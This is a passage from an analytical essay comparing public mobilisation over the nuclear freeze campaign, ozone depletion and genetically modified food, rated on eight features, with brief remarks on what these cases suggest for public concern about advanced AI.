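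On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, a crowd marched from the UN building in New York to a rally in Central Park. Wittner puts the crowd at nearly a million people, and *Calling to Halt*, a history of the campaign, puts it at about three-quarters of a million. By either estimate, it was the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. Wisconsin voters approved a freeze that September, and voters in eight of nine other states approved one in November. Together with ballots in the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, these votes covered about a third of the American electorate. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% supported a freeze and 20% opposed it.

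Europeans had a more specific target. In December 1979 NATO decided to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, in response to new Soviet missiles. The first were due in late 1983, so campaigners had a deadline and a list of bases. About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981 and 400,000 in Amsterdam the next month. Women set up a protest camp outside the Greenham Common air base in England and stayed for years. In October 1983 more than half a million people marched in The Hague. The first missiles still arrived in Britain and West Germany the following month.

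### Picturing a war that had not happened

Two nuclear powers had never fought a nuclear war, but the public knew of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people could remember conventional bombing. The paediatrician Helen Caldicott, who had revived Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1978, added local detail by touring the country and describing what a single warhead would do to each town where she spoke. Activists called this speech the "bombing run", and hundreds of them learned to give it.

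Most people's pictures of nuclear war were vaguer. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 surveys and experiments. Americans asked to describe a nuclear war gave about twice as much abstract as concrete material, and said more about ruined buildings than about injured people. One respondent said, "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up." Most people did share the expectation that they would probably die, and the share who rated their own chances of survival as poor had grown from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70%.

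About 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze, but most of them wrote no letters, gave no money and signed no petitions. Activists' attitudes were only slightly stronger than other people's. They differed much more in what psychologists call political efficacy, the belief that ordinary citizens could make governments reduce the danger. They also thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and pictured it in more detail than other people did. Their sense of efficacy and their attention to nuclear war could partly be results of activism, since organising against a war gives people reasons to think about it and allies who say it can be stopped.

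*Scared stiff* (1986), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a listener who interrupted a speaker's description of a nuclear attack to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" It argues that many people had gone numb to avoid an intolerable fear, that frightening them further would only make them more numb, and that the freeze attracted millions in 1982 because it offered credible hope. The experiments it reviews do not settle the point. Frightening messages usually changed behaviour more than mild ones, but the experiments tried to get students to brush their teeth or stop smoking, and nobody had tested audiences who were already terrified.

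### A simple demand at a tense moment

A voter could understand the freeze without knowing how many warheads a missile carried. Supporters also had an answer to the objection that the Soviet Union might cheat. In a Californian advertisement shown on *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, a 1982 edition of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the actor Judd Hirsch promised "No trusting; no guesswork", because any deal would have to be verifiable. The freeze would cost ordinary people nothing and was expected to save public money. New Jersey's ballot question, reprinted in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, asked voters to support spending the savings on "human needs and tax reduction". The June rally had a similar slogan. Some of those who marched or voted must have cared about schools and hospitals as well as survival, but it is impossible to say how many.

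Nuclear weapons had existed since 1945, so their destructiveness cannot explain why the protests came when they did. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* covers 1963 to 1980, when most Americans paid nuclear weapons little attention. The 1963 treaty that ended most above-ground tests had removed the fallout scare of the 1950s, but the arsenals kept growing.

Relations between the superpowers broke down at the end of the 1970s, and Reagan's officials then began to talk about surviving a nuclear war. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defence, recommended digging a hole and covering it with doors and earth, and said that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it." *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) cites a late 1981 poll in which three-quarters of Americans expected nuclear war within a few years. That figure probably overstates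 what people believed, since people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. But the fear was real, and a study cited in Powell's University of Chicago thesis found that some young Americans already despaired over nuclear war before scientists warned in 1983 that its smoke could cool the whole planet.

Although no bomb had gone off, people saw signs of worse to come in the speeches, budgets and missile deployments of governments that already had the means to carry out the threat. By then, Forsberg's proposal was more than a year old and available to anyone who became frightened.

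### What *The Day After* did to its viewers

On 20 November 1983 the ABC television network broadcast *The Day After*, a film in which Soviet missiles destroy Kansas City and the people of nearby Lawrence, Kansas, die slowly of radiation sickness. About 100 million Americans watched. Freeze groups organised viewing parties and expected the film to bring them recruits, while conservatives feared it would cause panic. Because ABC had announced the date, researchers could question people before the broadcast, which is seldom possible with an accident.

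For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought more about nuclear war, rated their chance of surviving one lower, had less desire to survive it and felt less able to prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activity, especially if they had seen the film. Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched, which Schofield and Pavelchak attributed to the publicity. Other news may have contributed, as American missiles were arriving in Europe and arms talks in Geneva collapsed in the same week.

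*The Day After* hardly changed opinions about policy. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random national samples before and after the film on the evening of its broadcast. They found no change in views of defence or nuclear war, though people did rally to Reagan. Nelson and Slem (1984) gave 370 students the same questionnaire eight days before the film and ten days after. Those who watched became significantly more anxious and more convinced of the harm a nuclear war would do, but their attitudes to arms control did not change significantly.

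Two smaller studies show how hard it was to isolate the film's effect. Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, predicted that viewers would become less willing to act because the film frightened them without offering a remedy. Among 63 students tested twice, viewers grew more negative about nuclear weapons, but the clearer shift was among non-viewers, who became more favourable to nuclear warfare. With so few students, this odd result may be due to chance. A dissertation, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, found that watching had no effect on attitudes or behaviour. However, people who already felt more control over politics were more likely to watch, so a simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers would overstate the film's effect.

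Fiske compared more than a dozen of these studies and concluded that the film mainly made nuclear war more salient, an effect that faded within several weeks. People did call anti-nuclear groups, mostly for information, but the counselling hotlines set up for distressed viewers received few calls. Roughly three-quarters of Americans already supported the freeze, so there were few left to convert, and these results don't show that frightening people about annihilation is useless. They do suggest that vividly showing 100 million people the horror of nuclear war was a poor substitute for giving them something to do about it.

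### Decline, and the argument over results

The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, after months of amendments that weakened it. The Republican Senate rejected a similar one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost 49 states in the presidential election. Press coverage had already fallen, and Reagan had offered an alternative response to the fear of nuclear war with his Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight. He had also claimed that foreign agents helped start the campaign, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it. In a TIME poll, only 32% of Americans saw the freeze as a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38% the previous June.

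The campaign's early success may also have hurt it. After winning hundreds of local votes, supporters had little left to do in their own towns, and the campaign never won nationally. In 1987 the organisation merged with an older peace group.

Whether the freeze campaign changed policy is still disputed, but Wittner argues that it did. In April 1982, a month after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later recalled the campaign as a serious threat to the weapons programme and perhaps to Reagan's chances in the 1984 election. Wittner adds that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who took office in 1985, met Western campaigners and adopted some of their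 ideas. In 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed to destroy all their land-based medium-range missiles, including those that Europeans had marched against.

There is also considerable evidence against the campaign's influence. Neither government negotiated the freeze, and the new missiles went into Europe despite the marches. Reagan believed that deploying them would bring the Soviets back to negotiations, and his admirers say that it did. The International Disarmament Institute points out that he had announced new arms talks a month before the Central Park rally, though the freeze was already a national issue by then. McFarlane's recollection is the best evidence that the campaign mattered, since he had organised the government's effort to defeat it. However, it is clearer evidence of pressure on the White House than of which decisions that pressure changed. The case for the film's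 influence is weaker. The television producer David Craig has argued, in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), that it helped to end the Cold War, and Reagan did write that it left him "greatly depressed", but Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

### Whether war memory makes this a special case

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach and colleagues, recognises that nuclear weapons are an awkward example for its argument and responds in a footnote. It says that two cities had been destroyed, every schoolchild had seen the pictures, and millions more people had lived through the firebombing of Europe and Asia. Nuclear war was therefore close enough to experience for people to relate it to themselves, which they cannot do with an AI takeover.

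The evidence on age fits this badly. In 1983 anyone with an adult memory of the war was nearly 60 or older, yet Fiske found that support for the freeze barely differed by age and that age did not reliably predict activism. Memories were also fresher during the quiet years after 1963. Americans at home had not lived under bombing. The war had left New Zealand almost untouched, yet some of the largest rallies in its history were against nuclear weapons. The footnote also assumes that *The Day After* changed public opinion and policy, which most of the studies contradict.

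Mobilising people against advanced AI would be harder than mobilising them against nuclear weapons because there is less evidence of the danger and no comparable images. Pictures from Hiroshima can show people who never saw a war what nuclear weapons do, and by the 1980s people argued about whether governments would use the weapons, not whether they worked. No such photograph exists for the dangers of advanced AI, and many people doubt that the machines could do what the warnings describe. The scale of the threat is a weaker explanation, since the thought of everyone dying did not stop Americans from joining the freeze, although it was seldom enough to make them join.

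### The freeze on the eight features

| Feature | Nuclear weapons, 1980–84 |
|---|---|
| Dread | Very high when people were asked, but most seldom thought about it |
| Novelty | Low: the weapons were 35 years old, though the missiles were new |
| Shared image | Strong: the mushroom cloud and the ruins of Hiroshima |
| Nearness | Built by campaigners, who described an attack on the listener's own town; in Europe, supplied by the missile bases |
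| Identifiable culprit | Clear: two governments, and for many Americans Reagan's in particular |
| Signal event | No accident; official talk of surviving a war, and the missile decision of 1979 |
| Affordable demand | Yes: one sentence, binding on both sides, at no cost to the voter |
| Organisations | Very strong: churches, unions, doctors and existing peace groups |

Public concern about nuclear war was broad and lasted longer than the issue's prominence or the mobilisation. The issue's prominence depended on events and news coverage, and had fallen by the 1984 election. Perhaps a million people demonstrated on one day and 2.3 million signed a petition, when, judging by polls, well over 100 million American adults supported a freeze. The campaign won a change in Reagan's language and a vote in the House. It shares credit for the treaties that followed with Gorbachev and Reagan himself,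 though how much it deserves is uncertain.

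## Ozone depletion: an invisible hazard that led to a treaty

The freeze campaign brought perhaps a million people to one rally, but neither superpower negotiated the freeze. Hardly anyone marched over the thinning of the ozone layer, yet only thirteen years after two chemists first described the danger, governments signed a treaty to halve their use of the chemicals responsible.

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A layer of it, 10 to 20 miles up, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which is a major cause of skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and especially aerosol cans, because they do not burn and are barely toxic. They react with so little that they survive long enough to drift up to the ozone layer. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees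 chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps, as NASA (2024) explains:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O₃ → Cl + 2 O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Some CFCs last a century or more, so the damage continues for decades after people stop emitting them. As with radon, nobody can see or smell the hazard, and no patient can trace a particular cancer to it.

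### The spray-can boycott, 1974–78

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their hypothesis about CFCs in *Nature* in June 1974. Americans had already heard that technology might harm the ozone layer. According to *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, ozone loss had become a political concern a few years earlier, in the debate over a planned fleet of supersonic airliners. In 1971, scientists estimated that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

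In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban CFC sprays immediately. The group cited a Harvard scientist's prediction that a tenth of the ozone layer would disappear within 15 years (Environmental Law Reporter, *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges*, 1975). The warning also reached television comedy when Mike, in an episode of *All in the Family*, called his wife's hair spray a killer.

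American shoppers reacted before the federal government did. Worldwide use of CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year, but fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975. Resources for the Future's *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout* attributes the decrease to bad publicity and places all of it in the United States. A recession may also have reduced sales, but Europe was in recession too and use there did not fall. In the United States, CFCs released from aerosols fell by about 41% before the federal ban took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

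In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) writes that American consumers quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The official figures suggest a smaller fall, and shoppers did not cause all of it, because many manufacturers were changing their propellants. SC Johnson, which makes household cleaners, dropped CFCs from its aerosols worldwide in 1975, although one industry executive urged it to wait for a longer study.

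Giving up CFC sprays was easy. People could buy roll-on deodorants, pump sprays or cans that used butane, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 1977) reported that products without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less. The boycott required so little sacrifice that it barely counts as mobilisation. But ease and price cannot fully explain it, because the alternatives used existing technology and millions of people had kept buying CFC sprays until they heard about the risk of skin cancer.

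Oregon banned CFC sprays in June 1975. The safety commission rejected the environmental group's petition the next month for lack of evidence, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation. The commission then granted the petition. In March 1978 three federal agencies ordered an end to non-essential CFC sprays, and from 15 October manufacturers could no longer make the gases for most aerosols. Some medical inhalers and other essential products were exempt.

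The boycott and the ban affected only one use of CFCs. The table adds up producers' sales of the two main types, using *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002), both published by the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC).

| Year | Aerosol sprays (thousand metric tons) | All other uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 432 | 318 | 751 |
| 1978 | 307 | 374 | 681 |
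| 1982 | 208 | 391 | 599 |
| 1987 | 225 | 582 | 807 |

Between 1976 and 1987, CFC sales for sprays almost halved, but other uses grew so much that total sales rose. Shoppers had given up a product they could recognise, but few would have known which gas was in their refrigerator or sofa cushions.

Most Europeans did not join in. Sunstein describes the European public as relatively indifferent, and European governments mostly settled for voluntary codes. British exports of CFCs earned foreign currency, and the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. American interest later faded. In 1982, members of the American delegation to international talks said they would not have banned the sprays in 1977 if they had known what they knew in 1982.

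### The Antarctic finding and the Montreal Protocol, 1985–87

Popular accounts often begin with the hole over Antarctica, but the order of events gives it a smaller part.

- **1983:** The United States began asking other countries to copy its aerosol ban. The talks were deadlocked through 1984.
- **March 1985:** Governments signed the Vienna Convention, which urged them to control CFC emissions but set no binding limits.
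- **May 1985:** British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957.
- **1986:** A review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded that growing CFC use would cause large ozone losses. DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of an international freeze on emissions.
- **December 1986:** Negotiations became serious. The Americans eventually proposed a 95% cut, while the European Community wanted a freeze.
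- **1987:** The US Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for a prompt cut of at least half and the virtual elimination of these chemicals.
- **September 1987:** In Montreal, governments agreed to halve CFC use by 1998. Developing countries got ten more years before their own cuts began.

The American government was therefore asking for international controls two years before anyone reported the hole. But it asked for much less in 1983 than in 1987, and the hole was reported in between. The encyclopedia entry *Ozone Hole* gives the image a central role in the treaty. Grundmann (2018) makes a more limited case in *Ozone and climate governance*. People had pictured the ozone layer as a fabric slowly wearing thin, and he argues that the hole made the problem seem urgent, partly because nobody had expected it.

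Other evidence suggests that the hole was less important. European governments knew about it as well as the Americans did, and they still resisted large cuts in 1987. When the diplomats signed, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole. Scholars still disagree about what a NASA panel on ozone trends established the following year. Sunstein says it identified CFCs as the primary cause of the hole, whereas Grundmann says it agreed that ozone was declining worldwide but not on the cause. American officials also based their forecasts on gradual worldwide thinning, expecting ozone losses of 15.7% by 2050 and 50% by 2100 if nobody acted.

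The hole probably brought the treaty sooner and may have made it stricter, but it did not start the push for one. The hole's effect is easier to see in 1992, when NASA warned that a second hole might open over the Northern Hemisphere, though none appeared that winter. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) recounts that *Time* put the danger on its cover and the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out. President George H. W. Bush then moved the deadline for a complete ban from 2000 to the end of 1995.

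### Ungar on the broken shield

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar thinks the image mattered more than this. His 1998 paper, *Bringing the issue back in*, compared public warnings about ozone loss with those about global warming. The two problems are similar in many ways, and both involve long-lived gases that spread around the world. Scientists and campaigners made more claims about warming, and in more public arenas, but the ozone warnings consistently achieved more. Ungar concluded that the amount of campaigning could not explain the difference, and that ozone had set off a "hot crisis", in which people felt the danger was concrete and close.

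Ungar developed the explanation two years later in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*. Most people know little science, so they need what he calls bridging metaphors to connect a scientific idea to something familiar. Journalists and scientists routinely described the ozone layer as a shield, and a shield should not have a hole in it. As Vice's *Finding the Right Metaphor for Apocalypse* explains his argument, anyone who had watched *Star Trek* knew what happens to a spaceship when its shields fail. In a passage reprinted in The New American's *Ozone Hole Again in the News, but Minus the Alarmism*, Ungar wrote that a greenhouse, by contrast, "seems like a benign and essential natural phenomenon".

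The ozone hole is an area where the ozone is up to two-thirds thinner, and it closes again for part of each year. Computer maps made it look like a literal hole, and the sociologist Riley Dunlap told The New Republic in *What the Ozone Scare Can and Can't Teach Us* that this image and the threat of skin cancer made the problem easy to convey. Susan Solomon, one of the scientists who studied the hole, also credits the cancer message in Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*. Sunstein adds that the danger affected something people enjoyed, lying in the sun.

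The image spread without much understanding of the science. According to *Ozone Hole*, it resonated widely with journalists, politicians and the public. But Meira Cartea (2016), in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, reports that eight out of ten Spaniards believed the hole was the key physical cause of climate change. In the usual version of this belief, the hole lets in more sunlight, which heats the planet. Sunstein notes that many Americans also cannot tell the two problems apart. The Spanish finding dates from long after the 1987 treaty, so it cannot show what people understood then. It does suggest that the image was strong, since people used it to explain a different problem, and that people can act on a warning without understanding the mechanism. An American in 1975 needed to know only that spray cans damaged something that protected people from skin cancer.

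Ungar's argument is weakest on timing, because the boycott happened about ten years before the ozone hole was news. The shield was already a familiar image at the time of the boycott, so part of his explanation still applies. But Europeans could picture a shield as easily as Americans could, and most of them kept buying the sprays. Comparing two problems also cannot separate the effect of a metaphor from the effects of other differences between them, the largest of which was the cost of solving them.

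### Substitutes, DuPont and the cost-benefit balance

CFCs were a small part of the world economy. Grundmann notes that five companies in four countries dominated production, and that substitutes were becoming available at low cost. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and The New York Times* (2019) adds that these companies made many other chemicals and could afford to lose this one. Fossil fuels, by contrast, are used throughout the economy, and many large companies sell little else.

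Soon after Molina and Rowland published, a senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel that their hypothesis was "purely speculative". The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975) record a DuPont representative saying at an April hearing that the company would withdraw the products if studies showed that they harmed the ozone layer. DuPont nevertheless lobbied against the strictest controls for years, and when it accepted a freeze in 1986 it still denied any imminent danger.

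Sunstein says the reasons for this change remain unclear, but suggests several. CFCs were not especially profitable, the company cared about its reputation, and it had made progress on substitutes that it could sell abroad if other countries had to give up CFCs too. The 1978 ban had also left American companies with less to lose from a treaty. Grundmann thinks they wanted the same rules to apply to their European rivals, who could still sell CFCs for sprays. If he is right, the boycott helped bring about the treaty in a way no shopper could have foreseen, because public alarm led to the American ban, which gave American industry a reason to want bans in other countries.

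Sunstein's own explanation is that the treaty was an extraordinarily good bargain for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country benefits of $3,575 billion in 1985 dollars, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if the United States had made the cuts alone, it would have gained $1,373 billion for the same cost. Most of the value came from preventing skin cancer, which the agency projected would kill more than five million Americans by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. These sums depend on guesses about the distant future and on giving considerable weight to future generations, but the estimated benefits were about 170 times the costs, so even very large errors would not have changed the conclusion.

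Critics doubt that such calculations drove the decision. A post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012) accuses Sunstein of rewriting history by reducing a long chain of events to an imaginary use of cost-benefit analysis. Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objects to the method itself and says the comparison with climate change understates the differences between the two problems. The chronology gives the critics some support. The United States had been pressing for international controls for four years when, in 1987, a study by Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle a dispute between the environment agency, which wanted strict controls, and the White House budget office, which did not. The study therefore better explains why the administration kept pressing for controls than why it started.

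Cost in a broader sense still explains the treaty better than the image does. Every government in Montreal had heard of the hole, but their positions followed their industries' interests. Britain, where ICI had most to lose, argued for delay. By 1990 ICI had seen that it could make money from substitutes, and the European Community was asking for a complete phase-out. Ungar's argument is more convincing about the American public, who had no new financial reason to give up their sprays in 1975. The image and the fear of cancer made people want to act, and cheap substitutes let them, and later their governments, do so without giving up much.

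### Strong policy, little protest

| Feature | Ozone depletion |
|---|---|
| Dread | Probably moderate: people feared skin cancer, but not sudden mass death |
| Novelty | High: scientists proposed the danger only in 1974 |
| Shared image | Strong: a shield from the start, and a shield with a hole from the mid-1980s |
| Nearness | Mixed: the hole was over Antarctica, but the spray can was in the bathroom and the cancer would be on one's own skin |
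| Identifiable culprit | Clear: a few chemical companies, though their customers shared the blame |
| Signal event | The hole, which injured nobody that anyone could name; the boycott came before it |
| Affordable demand | The strongest of the eight: most people could switch products and save money |
| Organisations | A capable environmental group and outspoken scientists, without a mass movement |

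Concern about ozone depletion was widespread in the United States and much weaker in Europe. US senators voted by wide margins to protect the ozone layer, but there is little sign that the issue decided how people voted in elections. People mobilised mainly by not buying certain products, and Grundmann describes public involvement as relatively low.

The policy response went much further than the protest. Only about 28% of the CFCs sold in 1987 went into sprays, but governments also phased out the rest, which went into refrigerators, foams and other products that shoppers had never boycotted. By the time Sunstein wrote, 183 countries had ratified the protocol and global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. UCAR's *Ozone past and future* describes NASA-based modelling which suggests that without controls, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared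 by 2065, and people at the latitudes of the United States would have burned in five to seven minutes of midsummer sun.

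## Genetically modified food: strong opposition without recorded deaths

In the 1970s Americans gave up spray cans over a hazard that most Europeans ignored. Twenty years later Europeans were more worried than Americans about genetically modified (GM) food. GM food comes from organisms whose genes scientists have altered directly, often by adding a gene from another species. Some GM maize carries a bacterial gene for a protein that kills caterpillars. American farmers adopted GM crops faster than they had adopted almost any earlier farming technology. European supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and the European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops for about six years.

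The same seeds were available on both sides of the Atlantic, so the hazard itself cannot explain the difference in opposition. Nor can deaths, because there is no record of anyone dying from eating a GM crop. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) quotes a 2012 statement in which the American Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that such food is no riskier than the same food from conventionally bred plants.

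### From tomato paste to a halt on approvals, 1996–2004

British shoppers did not object to GM food at first. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a report for Parliament's science office, describes fairly favourable press coverage and high public support from 1973 to 1996. Cheese made with an enzyme from GM yeast went on sale in the early 1990s, and two supermarket chains began selling GM tomato paste in 1995–96. The tins were labelled as GM and cost less than ordinary paste, and most customers had no complaints.

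In March 1996 the health minister, Stephen Dorrell, announced that people had caught a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness. The most likely source was beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. BSE had spread among cattle through feed made from animal remains. The government had insisted for years that the beef was safe.

American GM soya reached Europe that autumn. According to *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper by the political scientist David Vogel (2001), GM beans made up about 2% of the American harvest, and exporters did not separate or label them. More than half of all processed foods contained soya, so shoppers could not tell whether they were eating GM soya. The EU had approved the beans, but food retailers demanded separate shipments. Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 metric tons unless the sellers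 could guarantee it contained no GM soya.

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Cloning is not genetic modification, and Dolly was not meant as food, but the news put biotechnology on the front pages a few months after the modified soya arrived. Its effect on opinion about food is therefore hard to separate from the soya's.

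Monsanto, the American company that developed the soya, spent $1.6 million on advertising in Britain and France in 1998. Before the campaign, 44% of British consumers viewed GM food negatively, and afterwards 51% did. Iceland, a frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced products without GM soya, and Sainsbury's and other supermarkets later removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

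In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a food scientist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said in a television documentary that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the work, and the institute suspended him. On 12 February 1999 the *Guardian* published a letter about his work from 22 scientists, and GM food then led the national press and broadcast news for eight to ten days. Durant and Lindsey show how quickly the argument spread from potatoes to labelling, organic farming, the power of multinational companies and the impartiality of ministers. The Royal Society judged Pusztai's experiments flawed in June, too late to affect the coverage much.

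Governments followed public opinion. In June 1999 EU environment ministers backed a moratorium on new GM products, though approvals had in practice stopped in 1998. From January 2000 the EU required a label on food that was at least 1% GM, but Vogel notes that hardly any food carried one, because shops had almost no GM food left to sell. The American share of Europe's maize imports fell from 86% in 1995 to 12% in 1999.

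By 2003 the United States had taken the EU to the World Trade Organization. According to GMWatch's *FSA says public lines up with government opinion*, the European Parliament voted that July for stricter labelling, partly so that GM approvals could resume. The EU approved a GM sweetcorn in May 2004. Several member states still ban the growing of particular GM crops.

### Trust in regulators as an explanation

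The best-known comparison of European and American attitudes is Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues' *Worlds apart?*, published in *Science* in 1999. It used a 1996 survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries and a 1997 American survey. According to George Gaskell's summary, quoted in the Irish Times' *Americans are 'more positive' about GM foods than Europeans*, Europeans were more anxious, trusted regulators less, and were more likely to connect GM food with "menacing images of adulteration, infection and monsters". Ignorance of biology does not explain the difference, because Americans did worse on the textbook questions.

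Vogel's explanation is that European regulators had lost the public's trust. BSE was the worst failure, but French officials had also let haemophiliacs receive blood contaminated with HIV, and in 1999 a scandal over dioxin in food brought down the Belgian government. Vogel cites figures showing that 90% of Americans believed what their Department of Agriculture said about biotechnology, while only 12% of Europeans trusted their national regulators. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because people may well believe a particular statement from an agency that they would not say they trust in general.

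Vogel also cites surveys that complicate this account. The 1995 question was whether genetic engineering was a serious health hazard, and the later one was whether genetic modification was a serious risk in food.

| Country | Serious hazard, 1995 | Serious risk, late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 85% | 65% |
| Austria | 60% | 69% |
| Germany | 57% | 50% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 39% |
| United States | 21% | 14% |

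Europeans were already much more worried than Americans before Dorrell's announcement. The most worried countries were Sweden and Austria, which BSE had hardly touched, and the British figure was the same after the crisis as before it. The table therefore suggests that Vogel overstates the case in calling it "impossible to exaggerate" the importance of BSE for European attitudes to GM food. BSE did matter, because the share of Britons who strongly opposed GM food rose from 29% in 1996 to 40% in 1998. It seems to have hardened existing doubts and made people distrust official reassurance.

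Vogel's case against the main rival explanations is stronger. If the European halt had been disguised protection for farmers, France should have led it, but the French government was one of the strongest supporters of GM crops in the early 1990s. European firms such as Novartis and Zeneca also sold GM seeds and suffered from the ban. A greater concern for natural food does not explain the opposition either, since Europeans ate plenty of processed food and complained little about pesticides. Americans were not unusually incautious in general. In 1989 an American campaign against Alar, a chemical that apple growers used, led to a ban despite little evidence that it endangered consumers.

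### What heavy coverage changed, and what it did not

*The Media and Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) compares British attitudes before, during and after the heavy reporting of spring 1999. People saw more risk in GM food during the coverage and less afterwards, as the amplification framework predicts. But they also came to see less benefit in it, and that change did not reverse. Their trust in the regulators did not change, perhaps because BSE had already damaged it.

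So the lasting effect of the coverage was to make people doubt that GM food was useful. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) reached a similar conclusion from the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. It found that some Europeans weighed risks against benefits, but others judged GM food almost entirely by its perceived benefits. Companies that set out to prove GM food safe were therefore addressing a concern that mattered little to many customers.

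By 1999, opposition to GM food had spread across much of Europe, but the same surveys found that people still favoured medical uses of biotechnology (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, *Biotechnology and the European public*). Diabetics inject insulin made by GM bacteria. This puts a GM product into the body more directly than eating soya does, but the benefit is obvious. People seem to give usefulness more weight than danger, as they did with AI in the survey by Brauner and colleagues.

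Before 1996, European newspapers printed more stories about food biotechnology than the *Washington Post*, mostly favourable ones, while European opposition was growing. Gaskell also suggested that people became suspicious because the subject kept appearing, whatever the articles argued. One American newspaper is weak evidence for that comparison, though Monsanto's advertising campaign had a similar result.

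### Why StarLink did not turn Americans against GM food

In September 2000 a consumer group found StarLink maize in American taco shells. Regulators had approved StarLink only for animal feed and industrial uses because its protein resembled known food allergens in several ways, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Manufacturers and restaurants eventually withdrew nearly 300 products. WRAL TechWire (2016) reported that a former executive of Aventis, which developed StarLink, later called it the third-biggest media story of the year.

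This looked like a better signal event than Pusztai's potatoes, because a GM ingredient that was illegal in human food had turned up in a familiar snack, whereas Pusztai had a disputed experiment on rats. Yet the sociologist Tom Hoban told The Western Producer in *Americans don't mind bio-engineered food* (2001) that polls showed shoppers had not stopped buying taco shells or corn chips. In a Reuters/Zogby poll of 1,210 adults in autumn 2000, however, which GMWatch's *'Yer Ass is Grass Aventis'* (2000) reproduces, a majority said the recalls raised concerns about food safety, and a third said farmers should not be allowed to grow GM crops at all.

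Americans probably stayed calm because their regulators looked competent. They had kept StarLink out of human food because it might cause allergies, and they acted quickly when it got in anyway. Pew Charitable Trusts describes an intensive effort by government and industry to contain the maize, and Aventis agreed to pay farmers a premium for the remaining crop. The CDC investigated people who reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that the StarLink protein had caused them. Americans could therefore see the affair as a violation of the rules. In Britain, officials had called beef safe for years and then had to admit that it might have killed people, so many Britons took BSE as proof that the rules were worthless.

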